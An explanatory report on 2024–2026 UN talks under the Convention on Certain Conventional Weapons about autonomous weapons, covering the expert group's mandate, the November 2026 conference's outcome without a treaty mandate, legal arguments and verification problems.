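A group of government experts worked on a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference in November was then to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

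*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals from October for negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Later that month, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

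The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will instead "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

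Existing law does require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use, but most governments at the conference answered that it was not designed for automated targeting. Commanders can meet a duty to take precautions only if they know roughly what a weapon will do, and the law sets no standard for how much testing that takes. The question is more urgent because Russia itself, according to Ukrainian intelligence reports cited by Just Security, deployed the V2U in February 2025, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets with no link to an operator.

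The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The new mandate is a little stronger than the old one, because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than a list of elements for one. But they still don't know whether the instrument will be legally binding, and a government may accept wording in a voluntary text that it would refuse in a treaty.

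The seven countries and their supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the consensus rule, as governments did for the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They would probably get a stronger text that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Any agreement would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting. Governments would need other evidence, such as protected records of who selected each target, and would have to be willing to share it with one another.
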